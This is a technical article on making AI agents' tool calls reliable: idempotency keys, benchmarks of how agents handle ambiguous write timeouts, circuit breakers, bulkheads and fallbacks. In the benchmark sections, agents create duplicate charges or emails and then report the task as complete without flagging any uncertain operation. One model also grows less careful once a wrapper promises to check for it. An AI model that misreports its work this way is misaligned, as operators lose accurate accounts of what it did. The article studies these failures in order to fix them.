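The latest dated version of the Model Context Protocol specification is from 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Li's September 2026 paper still calls for a standard argument for idempotency keys, although it cites the June 2025 version. Li also asks for a declared way to read back every write, and for documented limits on how long requests can stay in progress and how long their effects take to appear. A group working on tool annotations lists four draft proposals, none with idempotency keys in its title (Model Context Protocol).

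Tool authors can support idempotency keys without waiting for a standard. They can add a key as an ordinary argument, explain it in the tool's description and pass it on to the service behind the tool. In Li's experiments, agents usually filled in such an argument when a tool had one. A harness could also send a key in the general metadata field of MCP messages without involving the model, but this works only if the server is written to look for it there.

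AWS recommends that before any action with side effects, the agent system check a store of earlier results under the same key and return the saved result if the action has already succeeded. It also recommends conditional writes so that two parallel retries can't both create a record. As in the payment service, the harness should write that record before it acts, because if it records only results, two retries could both act before either result is saved.

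Such a store is useful but can't replace an idempotency key that the tool checks. If the harness crashes after sending an email but before saving the result, it will find a claim with no outcome when it restarts. The claim is a good reason not to resend the email blindly, but the harness can't determine whether the first one was sent.

AWS also asks developers to pass keys to outside services and sub-agents. For example, a main agent that hands order 5521 to a sub-agent could pass along the order's key. The sub-agent's harness would then derive one key from it for the charge and another for the receipt. If the main agent hands over the same subtask twice, both sub-agents derive the same keys, so the second charge has no effect.

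AWS suggests checking that the mechanism works by counting how often a retry returns a saved result. If the keys are content hashes, that count also includes every intended payment that the system wrongly treated as a repeat. A developer can find those payments by comparing the number of distinct orders with the number of charges.

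## What agents do when a write times out

An idempotency key prevents a double charge only if the tool accepts one and the agent sends it. Otherwise the result depends on what the agent does after the timeout. Several groups measured this in 2026, all with simulated services. The largest experiment is in Li's paper, which also proves that lookups alone cannot guarantee exactly-once success.

### Counting what really happened

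Li built a benchmark called LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve task templates cover routine work, such as charging three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. The agent can use the services' own tools, let simulated time pass, ask a human operator for help, and finish with a report that lists any operations it is unsure about.

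In most runs, or episodes, LIMBO causes one of twelve kinds of fault at one chosen write. Some faults come with a clear message, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, and agents handled those well, with duplicates in 0.4% of episodes. The faults in the table below are harder because agents can't tell from the reply what happened to the write. The last column covers the six models that Li classes as frontier, or most capable.

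| Fault | Agent receives | What happened to the write | Episodes with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | HTTP 500 | It took effect | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered it twice | 74% |

A program grades each episode from a ledger of every effect that occurred. Li tested nine models in a basic agent loop and some of them in three widely used harnesses, for a total of 25,930 episodes.

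LIMBO also includes timeouts and 500 errors where the write never ran. The agent gets the same reply as when the write did run, so it can't score well by always retrying or by never retrying. Li took this pairing of cases from Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which used 81 templates for software engineering tasks. Li reports that the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

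*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once with a fault and once without, to tell whether an agent failed because it could not recover or because it could not do the task at all. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When the acknowledgement of a write was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where they had completed the fault-free version.

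All of these studies are preprints or similarly early publications. The number of episodes makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because LIMBO's episodes come from twelve templates and UndoBench's main results come from twelve workflows. Li registered the hypotheses in advance but added several experiments afterwards, including the ones with keys on every write and with long waits. Those would be the first to replicate because they are the most relevant to practice.

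### Why a lookup settles some faults and not others

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the write had gone through before retrying it. This works when only the acknowledgement is missing, because the agent can find the completed write, such as a charge, in the records and move on. The two weaker models in the pooled results, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, checked less often and duplicated 18% of these writes, and 47% after a misleading 500 error. In one such episode, GPT-5.4 mini received a 500 from the email tool, immediately sent the same email again and reported the task as complete.

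The same check fails when the request is still on its way. One episode with Claude Opus 5.5 went as follows:

1. The agent published a release announcement on LinkedIn, and the call timed out.
2. It listed the recent LinkedIn posts and did not find the announcement.
3. It published the announcement again, and this time the call succeeded.
4. It opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported that everything was done.
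5. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original post appeared as well.

Nothing in these steps is careless, but the lookup came before the original post took effect, as in the earlier noon example.

Agents that waited longer did no better. In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Nearly all involved tools whose lookups lag behind writes, and the agents waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. Suppose a call times out after 30 seconds and lookups lag by two minutes. The agent checks at 150 seconds, but the write takes effect at 90 seconds and isn't visible until 210. Agents that never sent the request again had duplicates in only 1% of 84 episodes.

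When a write is redelivered, only an idempotency key on the first attempt can prevent a duplicate. The results for each model show that the choice of model makes little difference in this case. The second column combines lost acknowledgements, misleading 500 errors and batches that stopped halfway.

| Model | Duplicates when a lookup can settle the fault | Late commit | Redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
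|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

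The redelivery rates are nearly identical because they depend mostly on LIMBO's tools. According to Li's list of the writes that a fault can hit, about a quarter either accept a key or are naturally idempotent. The other three quarters will produce a duplicate whatever the agent does. The same models would have produced a figure lower than 74% on a benchmark where more writes accept keys.

The models differ on late commits, although the intervals are wide (13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra, 51% to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5). In the LinkedIn task, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of guessing, and only one post appeared. The simulated operator replies after 15 minutes, which probably helped because a write delayed by 90 seconds has already committed by then.

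Despite this caution, agents completed 99% of the tasks when the request had never run, and created duplicates in 0.6%. They did not seem to take more care with actions that cannot be undone. They retried emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible writes in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Model, tool contract or harness

Li also estimated how much the model, the tool contract and the type of fault each contribute to duplicates. Li fitted a regression that predicts duplicates from these factors, then used Shapley decomposition to divide its explanatory power among them. This method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors can enter the regression.

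For faults that a lookup can settle, the model accounts for 53% of the explained variation and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounts for 8% and the contract for 81%. The type of fault accounts for the rest. In a separate experiment that also varied the harness, the harness accounted for 3% in the first group of faults and 0% in the second, although Li had predicted at least 10% overall.

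These shares depend on which models are compared and how the faults are grouped. The harness experiment used only frontier models, which behave alike after a lost acknowledgement, and the model's share on those faults fell to 39%. Including weaker models would have raised it. The split between the two groups of faults was added later. In the analysis Li registered, which pools them, the model accounts for only 9%.

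Duplicate rates in LIMBO varied little between harnesses, from 26% in the basic loop to 30% in Codex CLI. Sah and colleagues independently found little difference in recovery rates, which were 47.0% with direct tool calls and 46.5% with the LangGraph framework. But Li gave every harness the same instructions and restricted it to the same tools where possible, which removes some of the differences a developer would see in practice.

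Within the contract, the way a tool lets the agent check matters in an unexpected direction. When a write had taken effect or was about to, frontier models duplicated it at these rates:

| What the tool offers | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| The write is idempotent by nature | 0% |
| It accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
| No key, and lookups are always current | 28% |
| No key, and lookups lag behind | 31% |
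| No key and no lookup | 13% |

Li concludes that a lookup that was fully up to date but couldn't show delayed or pending writes was worse than none. Agents without a lookup asked the operator in 87% of episodes, while those with one checked, found nothing and resent the request. The comparison covers only one tool, for posting to X, and an operator who always answers truthfully, which is too little evidence to justify removing lookups. It does suggest that a tool's description should warn when an empty result doesn't rule out a pending request.

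### Offering a key on every write

In the normal version of LIMBO, only two of the eleven write paths that need an idempotency key accept one. Li made all eleven accept one, explained the new argument in the tool descriptions and changed nothing else. Four models then attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, without being told to. Their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery.

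The agents themselves caused most of the remaining duplicates. Across the late-commit experiments with keys, 432 retries reused the original key and none created a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate.

Sah and colleagues found a similar result using the opposite approach. Their harness attached an idempotency key to every write, but only three of the twelve workflows had a service that recognized it. Recovery rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, which could be due to chance with so few workflows. They then made all twelve services recognize keys and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. In most of the 21 remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

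How much idempotency keys help with writes that stop halfway depends on what a key does. LIMBO's services resume an interrupted batch where it stopped, and keys reduced duplicates in these batches from 25% to zero. In UndoBench, a key on each call only prevents that call from running twice and doesn't repair a half-finished operation. Agents with keys recovered from none of the interruptions in four multi-part operations, such as a database migration. A lookup before each retry rescued only one of the four. In the operation that used Git, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt, so the lookup didn't help without a way to clean up.

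### Retrying out of the model's sight

Many client libraries retry failed requests by default. Li tested a client that retried requests up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors before returning anything to the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the client created duplicates before the model could check whether the first write had succeeded.

The client also removed most of the advantage of a better model. The four models scored between 59% and 79% without it and between 48% and 51% with it. A team that tracked only task completion, tool calls and speed would have kept the client, because agents made 6.6 tool calls per episode instead of 8.7, simulated time fell by more than half, and task success stayed at 100% if one ignores the duplicates.

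UndoBench reports duplicates in 53.3% of runs under "naive retry", a policy that repeats a failed call up to three times after any error. The policy probably accounts for more of this rate than the models' judgment does. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 65.6% of its UndoBench runs under that policy. In LIMBO, where it could choose how to respond, its duplicate rate was 14% for faults where a lookup could show whether the write had succeeded. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only rough.

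### How long to wait before looking

Li tested a wrapper (software between the agent and its tools) that intercepts a repeated write. The wrapper waits for a set time plus the documented lag, then lets the write through only if a lookup still finds nothing. With a fixed 90-second delay, exactly-once success was 43% with a 60-second wait and 99% with a 120-second wait.

Li then drew the delays at random from between 40 seconds and two hours, with equal probability for each doubling. Under this distribution, the chance that a request has landed within w seconds is

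ln(w / 40) / ln(7,200 / 40)

so each doubling of the wait adds only about 13 percentage points. One hour covers 87% of delays in theory and covered 82% in the sample that Li drew.

| Policy | Exactly-once success | Simulated minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes, then look | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | 84% | 49.9 |
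| Key on every write, no added wait | 92% | 0.9 |

Li chose this distribution instead of measuring one, so the exact percentages would differ for real services. In the simulation, waiting just over two hours would have covered every delay, but few real services document a maximum delay.

### A wrapper that made one model less careful

The simplest protective wrapper checks whether the write already took effect before it allows a retry. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that does this and also attaches idempotency keys, using one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in 300 runs on two tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

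The comparison favors the wrapper because the unprotected agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li tried a wrapper modelled on theirs, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% exactly-once success, GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%, and the weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash rose from 59% to 62%. A wrapper that checks on the agent's behalf adds little if the agent already checks. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) therefore uses blind retry only as a lower reference point and calls for a stronger comparison that combines lookups, waits and keys.

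Mansoor and colleagues also tested their wrapper without retries. It checked whether the action had happened and, if not, reported a failure. This version did about as well as the full one, so most of the benefit came from not repeating actions that had already succeeded. Task success was 80%, compared with 72% for the full wrapper, and duplicates occurred in 20% of runs, compared with 28%.

Li's own wrapper, the "guard", goes further. It attaches keys where tools accept them, looks again after the documented lag, blocks a repeat it can't verify, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash from 59% to 76%, but it made GPT-6 Sol slightly worse, from 79% to 76%. Under late commits, that model's behavior changed considerably:

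| GPT-6 Sol under late commits | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the operator | 12% | 3% |
| Looks, then retries | 59% | 88% |
| Creates a duplicate | 50% | 71% |

Li's explanation is that the model left the problem to the guard because the guard's message said it would check before any identical retry. The guard's lookup can't show a pending request either, so the retry went through. This is plausible but not quite established, because Li tested the guard without its message only on the two models that the guard helped most, and GPT-6 Sol was not one of them. The duplicate rate in that test stayed at 36%. Until someone runs the test on GPT-6 Sol, it seems sensible for a wrapper's message to state that the outcome is unknown without saying that the wrapper will find out.

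### Reporting success after a duplicate

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so someone reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Some of these reports were reasonable given what the agent knew. After a redelivery, for instance, the agent had received only a plain success message. The reports after late commits are harder to excuse, because the agent had seen a timeout, had resent the request without a key, and could easily have listed the operation as uncertain. A harness can add that note itself, since it has a record of every write that timed out.

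### How much the instructions matter

Every LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. Few real users write that, so Li removed it and repeated the episodes with six models. For faults that a lookup can settle, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% overall, from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. It rose from 58% to 71% under late commits and barely changed under redelivery. The headline figure of 0.5% therefore applies to capable models given a clear instruction.

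Telling agents how far a tool's lookups lag behind also reduced duplicates. When Li deleted this information, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent made no clear difference (24%). Perhaps the models already treat charges and emails as non-idempotent but cannot infer that a search index is two minutes out of date.

Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, found that wording had a much larger effect on whether agents recovered at all. When the timed-out write had never taken effect, agents made a valid recovery in 39 of 576 episodes with the original task description and in all 576 with a clearer one. Adding only a definition of the required effect led to valid recoveries in 276 of 288 episodes, and adding only instructions on how to recover led to them in all 288. A low recovery score may therefore reflect an unclear task rather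 than a model's inability to recover.

### When a retry counts as justified

LIMBO grades what happened, so a reckless retry scores well if the original request happened to fail. Liu and colleagues grade the decision itself in RetryBench. Their rule accepts a retry in two situations:

- The agent reuses the original key for the same request, and the service guarantees that a repeat with that key has no further effect.
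- The evidence proves that the original attempt has ended, had no effect and can't take effect later.

An empty lookup alone proves neither. RetryBench applies the rule by having the model make one decision after a timeout and a "not found" result, then playing that decision out in every situation that fits the evidence. The cells show how many times the action takes effect, and the correct number is one.

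| Decision | The original failed | It is still running | It took effect, but the lookup is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying without the original key gives the correct result in one of the three situations, but it is still unjustified under the rule. An agent that leaves the write unresolved never creates a duplicate, but its task counts as unfinished because it could have finished safely. If only duplicates were counted, this agent would score as well as one that retried with the original key.

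Liu and colleagues tested how easily a model loses track of the right key. They gave the model the original key and told it that only this key would protect a retry. In some versions of the prompt, they added one line with a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the protected retry in 40 of 40 decisions without the extra line, in 39 of 40 when the line called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", and in 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions with that last label, the model used the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times.

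Other phrasings gave a similar gap, 27 of 120 against 113 of 120. Denying that the decoy was a recommendation did not reliably help. Luna made 39 protected retries out of 40 with "not suggested for use", but only 25 out of 40 with "not an endorsement". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made the protected retry every time with each of the four original versions. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on. An agent could encounter such a decoy in a log or an old example, which is another reason for the harness to supply the saved key itself.

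The order of the options also affected what the models chose. In a version with no key to reuse, GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list and in 97% when it came later. GPT-5.4 showed a similar shift. Most of the effect came from two of the benchmark's four tasks, and Liu and colleagues offer no firm explanation for it.

Testing one decision at a time can miss duplicates that an agent sends later. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter open in all 128 decisions, which looks like extreme caution, but in LIMBO it duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, but LIMBO also lets an agent make up to 40 tool calls, so a model that declines to retry on one turn can still send the charge again a few turns later.

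## Stopping calls to a failing tool: circuit breakers and bulkheads

An agent that gives up on a failing tool may call it again a few turns later, and other agents that use the tool will keep calling it. A circuit breaker sits between the agents and the tool and rejects every call, however the model words it, until there is reason to think the tool has recovered.

### The three states

Engineers usually credit the circuit breaker to Nygard's *Release It!*, and Netflix's Java library Hystrix made it popular. According to Krasnovsky and Zorkin, Hystrix is no longer maintained, and newer tools such as resilience4j have replaced it. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* documentation describes three normal states, whose names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

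| State | What happens to a call | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker records the result | The breaker opens when the share of failures among recent calls reaches a threshold, once it has recorded a minimum number of calls |
| Open | The breaker rejects it immediately | The breaker becomes half-open after a waiting period |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through, and the breaker rejects the rest | The breaker closes if the share of failed trials is below the threshold, and otherwise opens again |

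By default, a resilience4j circuit breaker opens when at least 50% of the last 100 calls have failed, and it can't open until it has recorded 100 calls. It stays open for 60 seconds, then allows ten trial calls. It can also open when too many calls are slow, but by default only calls that take more than a minute count as slow.

Suppose 200 agents each call a search tool once every 20 seconds, for a total of 10 calls per second. The harness runs a breaker with these defaults. After working normally, the tool starts returning an immediate error to every call and continues for five minutes.

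1. In the first five seconds, 50 calls fail. The last 100 calls now consist of 50 successes and 50 failures, so the breaker opens.
2. For the next 60 seconds, the breaker rejects all 600 calls.
3. At 65 seconds, it lets ten trial calls through. They all fail, and it opens again at 66 seconds.
4. The same thing happens at 126, 187 and 248 seconds.
5. The tool recovers at 300 seconds. The breaker is still open and rejects another 90 calls that would have succeeded.
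6. At 309 seconds, ten trial calls succeed and the breaker closes.

The breaker cut the number of calls the tool received during the outage from 3,000 to 90 (50 + 4 × 10), a 97% reduction. It also blocked 90 calls that would have succeeded after the tool recovered. A shorter waiting period would block fewer of those calls but send more trial calls to the tool while it is still down.

If the calls hung for ten seconds instead of failing immediately, the breaker would record each failure ten seconds late. It would open after 15 seconds, by which time the agents would have sent 150 calls.

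### Choosing the settings

A breaker that opens too easily blocks a healthy tool. *Semian*, a Ruby library Shopify has run since 2014, opens a breaker after a fixed number of errors within a set period. For a service with a 0.1% error rate and a threshold of three errors, Shopify puts the chance of a false alarm at 0.0000001%, which is 0.001³, the chance that three particular calls all fail. But if a program makes 1,000 calls within the period, the chance of at least three errors is about 8%.

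A threshold based on the share of failures adjusts for volume but is unreliable for small samples. Suppose a tool normally fails 10% of the time, and the breaker opens at 50%. If the breaker judges calls in batches of five, it has an 82% chance of opening by accident at least once in 1,000 calls. With batches of 20, the chance is about 0.04%. Microsoft (2025) advises developers to use their own logs to find the minimum number of calls the breaker should judge, by dividing peak traffic into 30-second windows, plotting the failure rate against the number of requests, and choosing the volume at which the rate settles.

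A trial call that hangs also ties up a worker. Napkin Math's *Napkin Problem 11* (2020) describes a web shop whose session store, which records who has logged in, stops responding. Each request waits five seconds for a timeout instead of finishing in 0.1 seconds, so the workers handle a fiftieth of their usual traffic. A simple breaker opens for 15 seconds after three timeouts and then closes fully, so it needs three more timeouts to open again, and each worker spends half its time waiting. If one failed trial reopened the breaker, each worker would wait for five seconds out of every 20 and keep 75% of its capacity.

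The waste adds up when a program depends on many services, each with its own breaker. In Shopify's example, a worker with two threads uses 42 separate Redis databases, all of which are down. Shopify's figures are consistent with this formula for the extra work:

extra load = (number of failed services × trial timeout) / (waiting period × threads)

With a trial timeout of 0.25 seconds and a waiting period of two seconds, the extra load is 263% of the worker's capacity. Shopify reduced this load to 4% by shortening the trial timeout to 0.05 seconds and lengthening the waiting period to 30 seconds. The shorter timeout was safe because 99% of healthy requests finished within that time. Hystrix had no separate timeout for trial calls, so a developer could not have shortened the trial timeout without also cutting off slow but healthy calls in normal operation.

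### When only part of a service has failed

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) argues that breakers conflict with the way engineers design large systems. He imagines a database that stores names from A to H on one server, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. A conference for people named Aaron overloads the first server. If the breaker opens, Jane and Tracy lose service even though their servers are working normally, and if it stays closed, it does nothing for the overloaded server.

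The outcome depends on how much traffic the failed server receives. If it receives 60% of the requests and fails them all, a breaker with a 50% threshold opens and blocks the 40% that would have succeeded. If it receives a third, the failure rate stays at 33% and the breaker never opens.

*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes similar problems at DoorDash, a food delivery company with more than 500 services. One example is based on a real incident in which a bug affecting one type of order broke cancellation for every order. In the example, cancelling takeout orders fails but cancelling delivery orders works. Both use the same function, so a breaker on that function blocks both.

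A breaker that covers too much can also block the calls an agent needs to recover. If charges start timing out and the harness has one breaker for the whole payment service, the breaker will also reject the lookups that could show which charges went through. Shopify warns of a similar problem with Redis. When the database runs out of memory, the errors open the breaker, which then blocks the commands that could free memory.

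The breaker should also count only errors that suggest the tool itself is failing. By default, resilience4j counts every exception as a failure, but Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* advises that some errors are a normal part of operation and should not open the breaker. At DoorDash, a bot crawling the site sent malformed requests. An internal service correctly rejected them, but another service turned the rejections into server errors, which opened a breaker and cut off other users. An agent that keeps sending invalid arguments could similarly cut off every agent that shares its breaker, so the harness should leave argument and permission errors out of the count.

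Cancelled calls need the same treatment. In another DoorDash case, a service called four others in parallel. One call failed immediately, and the program cancelled the rest. A breaker counted the cancellations as failures and opened against a service that had not received any requests. A harness that runs tool calls in parallel and cancels the rest after one error could open a breaker in the same way.

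### Three replies to the criticism

One option is to narrow each breaker's scope, and Meiklejohn and colleagues propose two designs for this. A path-sensitive breaker keeps separate counts for each chain of calls that leads to a request, and a context-sensitive breaker also considers the request's arguments. The context-sensitive breaker could separate takeout from delivery orders even when both go through the same functions, but someone has to choose which arguments matter.

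Narrower breakers take longer to open because each one handles fewer calls. If the 10 calls per second in the search example were spread evenly over 20 operations, each breaker would need 200 seconds instead of 10 to collect 100 calls. Meiklejohn and colleagues list the effect of narrower breakers on detection speed as an open question. For a payment tool, separate breakers for charges and lookups would be a sensible minimum.

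Another option is a circuit breaker that blocks only retries, so Jane's and Tracy's first attempts still go through. When Brooker simulated this with 100 clients, the breaker added no load at high failure rates, but it began to open at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the failure rate from only its own few calls. A retry budget also lets first attempts through and doesn't switch abruptly between allowing and blocking retries, but it permits some extra load throughout an outage. Neither method stops callers from waiting on a tool that hangs, and both would count a model's reworded call as a first attempt.

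The remaining option is to reject only some of the calls. Semian has an experimental breaker that adjusts the share it rejects, r, according to how far the error rate exceeds its normal level, δ. It raises r when the following quantity is positive and lowers it when negative:

P = δ − (1 − δ) × r

The rejection rate should therefore settle at r = δ / (1 − δ). If one of Brooker's three servers fails and each receives a third of the requests, δ is about 1/3 and r is 1/2. The breaker then also rejects half the requests to the two healthy servers, and overall success falls from 67% to 33%. That might be worthwhile if the lighter load lets the failed server recover, but the breaker still rejects requests without distinguishing Aaron's from Jane's.

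Brooker's criticism is strongest for large services with many independent parts. It matters less for a small tool that depends on one database, because one failed call is good evidence that the next will also fail.

### How one slow tool can occupy every worker

A breaker does nothing until calls have failed, and a tool that hangs can cause trouble before then. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, shows how quickly. In a steady system, the average number of calls in progress is

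L = λ × W

where λ is the number of calls that arrive per second and W is how long each one takes.

Suppose a harness has 50 workers that each handle one tool call at a time. Each second it receives 30 searches, which take 0.5 seconds each, and 5 page loads, which take one second each. On average, searches occupy 30 × 0.5 = 15 workers and page loads occupy 5, leaving 30 free.

Now the page loader hangs, and each call takes 20 seconds to time out. Page loads would need 5 × 20 = 100 workers, twice as many as exist. They occupy the 30 free workers and the 5 they already had in about seven seconds, well before the first timeout, so a breaker has no failures to count yet. The two tools together would need 115 workers, so the harness can complete only 50/115, or 43%, of its calls. The search tool is healthy, but most searches wait in a growing queue.

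A bulkhead prevents this by limiting how many workers each tool can occupy. With a limit of 15 for the page loader, at least 35 workers remain for searches, which need 15. The harness immediately rejects most page loads, but these would have timed out anyway.

The limit has to leave room for normal variation. If page loads arrive at random and excess calls don't queue, the Erlang B formula predicts that a limit of 10 would reject 1.8% of healthy page loads and a limit of 15 would reject 0.02%. Semian's documentation assumes that each worker has a 10% chance of using a database at any moment. On a server with 20 such workers, there is a 1.1% chance that six or more need the database at once, in which case a limit of five would reject a call. The documentation underestimates this problem because it puts the chance that five workers use the database at once at 0.001%, which is 0.1⁵, the chance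 for five particular workers.

Mohammad notes that the main drawback of bulkheads is that they leave some capacity unused. In the example, a rush of page loads could not use more than 15 workers even if all the others were idle.

Breakers and bulkheads work best together. Before making a call, Semian checks the breaker and then whether the database has a free slot. During an outage, the bulkhead guarantees a minimum capacity from the start, and the breaker frees most of the remaining workers once it opens. A breaker alone doesn't limit how many calls run at once. In resilience4j, if 20 threads try to make a call while the breaker is closed, all 20 go ahead.

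Shopify says the problem is less pressing for programs that can do other work while they wait. Many agent harnesses can, but their agents may share a limited number of browser sessions or database connections, which a hanging tool can use up in the same way. A single agent that makes one call at a time needs a timeout rather than a bulkhead, because it has no other calls to protect.

### Where to put the breaker in an agent system

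One agent in the search example would need 33 minutes to make the 100 calls that resilience4j requires by default, and the five-minute outage would have ended by then. Lowering the minimum to three or four calls would cause false alarms. In Brooker's simulation, which divided a fixed amount of traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, the breakers also opened too early as each client's share shrank. Token buckets had the opposite problem because they started full and each client made too few calls to empty its own. An agent working alone is therefore better off with the stopping rule described earlier, which uses what the developer already knows about a tool's faults rather than an estimate of its error rate.

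A harness that serves many agents can combine their call results in one shared breaker. If each of the 200 agents gave up after three failures, the tool would receive 600 failed calls. The shared breaker in the example opened after 50, and it protected agents that started later from their first call onward.

Sharing a breaker is harder when the harness runs on many machines. Shopify decided against sharing across machines for Semian because the machines would need a common data store, which could also fail. A reasonable compromise is one breaker per harness process, provided each process handles enough calls. Another option is to send all tool calls through one service that keeps the count. Engineers at Slack did something similar for software builds. They put breakers in Checkpoint, the service that coordinates the work, and Checkpoint then delayed or dropped requests.

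If the harness lets an agent's next call through as a trial, that call might be a $40 charge, and a timeout would leave it unclear whether the charge went through. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that some breakers can instead query a health check, a request that only checks whether a service can accept work. For tools that write, the harness should use a health check or a harmless lookup, although a working lookup doesn't prove that charges work.

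Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe an agent framework for small language models that includes most of these components:

- Its breaker has the usual three states and keeps a separate record for each provider, so one failing provider doesn't disable the others.
- Its bulkhead limits the number of calls in progress for each resource and holds a short queue for bursts.
- Its retries use full jitter. They apply only to rate limits and temporary errors, never to authentication failures, model refusals or invalid requests.
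- Its timeouts pass on the overall deadline.
- Its fault injector can produce timeouts, server errors, rate limits, slow replies, partial replies and malformed data, and can repeat the same sequence in later tests.

The retry rule depends on the type of error and includes no condition for whether a call writes data, so a developer would still need idempotency keys for payments. The list of injected faults also lacks late commits and duplicate deliveries, which caused most of the duplicates in Li's experiments. Srivastava and colleagues report task success, speed and memory use for the framework as a whole, but their description of the breaker includes no measurements of its effect.

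Mohammad's review includes a small test of a breaker, though not with agents. When a service slowed from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds, retries with backoff and jitter left 6% of requests failing, and limited retries with a breaker left 3%. The 99th percentile of response time fell from 1,400 to 1,100 milliseconds. That last figure is hard to interpret, because if 97% of requests succeeded, most should have taken at least 1,500 milliseconds. Mohammad doesn't report how long the slowdown lasted or whether a fallback answer counted as a success.

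### What to tell the model

When a breaker rejects a call, the harness has to return something to the model. A vague error such as "search failed" may lead the model to reword the query or try another tool that depends on the same database. The breaker keeps those calls away from the failing tool, but each one still uses a turn and tokens. Because rejections are immediate, a looping agent can also use up its turns faster than it would with a slow tool.

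When the breaker rejects a call, the harness can give the agent more information than an ordinary error message would, for example: "Customer search is down for all agents. This call was not sent and changed nothing. Rewording it will not help. The next check is in 40 seconds. Invoice search uses the same database and is also down." A rejection by the breaker is one of the few errors that prove an action didn't happen. It proves this only for the rejected call, so if an earlier charge timed out before the breaker opened, the message should add that the outcome of that charge is still unknown.

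A full bulkhead needs a different message from an open breaker. Semian has separate errors for the two, and the distinction is useful to a model too. When the bulkhead is full, the tool may have room again in a second, so a short wait makes sense. When the breaker is open, no call can succeed before the next trial.

The message shouldn't promise that the harness will complete the call later, unless it will. In Li's experiments, GPT-6 Sol became less careful after a wrapper offered to check its retries, and this promise could have a similar effect. A developer could also remove the tool from the model's list until the tool recovers. This prevents further calls, but it usually changes the beginning of the prompt, so the provider can't reuse the cached history. The model also may not know why the tool is gone.

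The harness can handle short waits without using tokens by pausing the agent until the next trial. It should first compare the wait with the time left for the task. If the next trial is 40 seconds away and the task has 30 seconds left, the agent has to finish without the tool.

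## Falling back without inventing an answer

An agent that must finish without one of its tools can still be useful if it delivers less than the user asked for and states what is missing. Online services have long done something similar, and their engineers have learned that a fallback can cause more damage than the original failure.

### How services degrade

AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* lists three things a service can return when a dependency is down: slightly stale data, alternative data or no data. For example, if a shop's recommendation service fails, its landing page can show yesterday's cached recommendations, show a general list of bestsellers, or leave out recommendations and show only the customer's orders.

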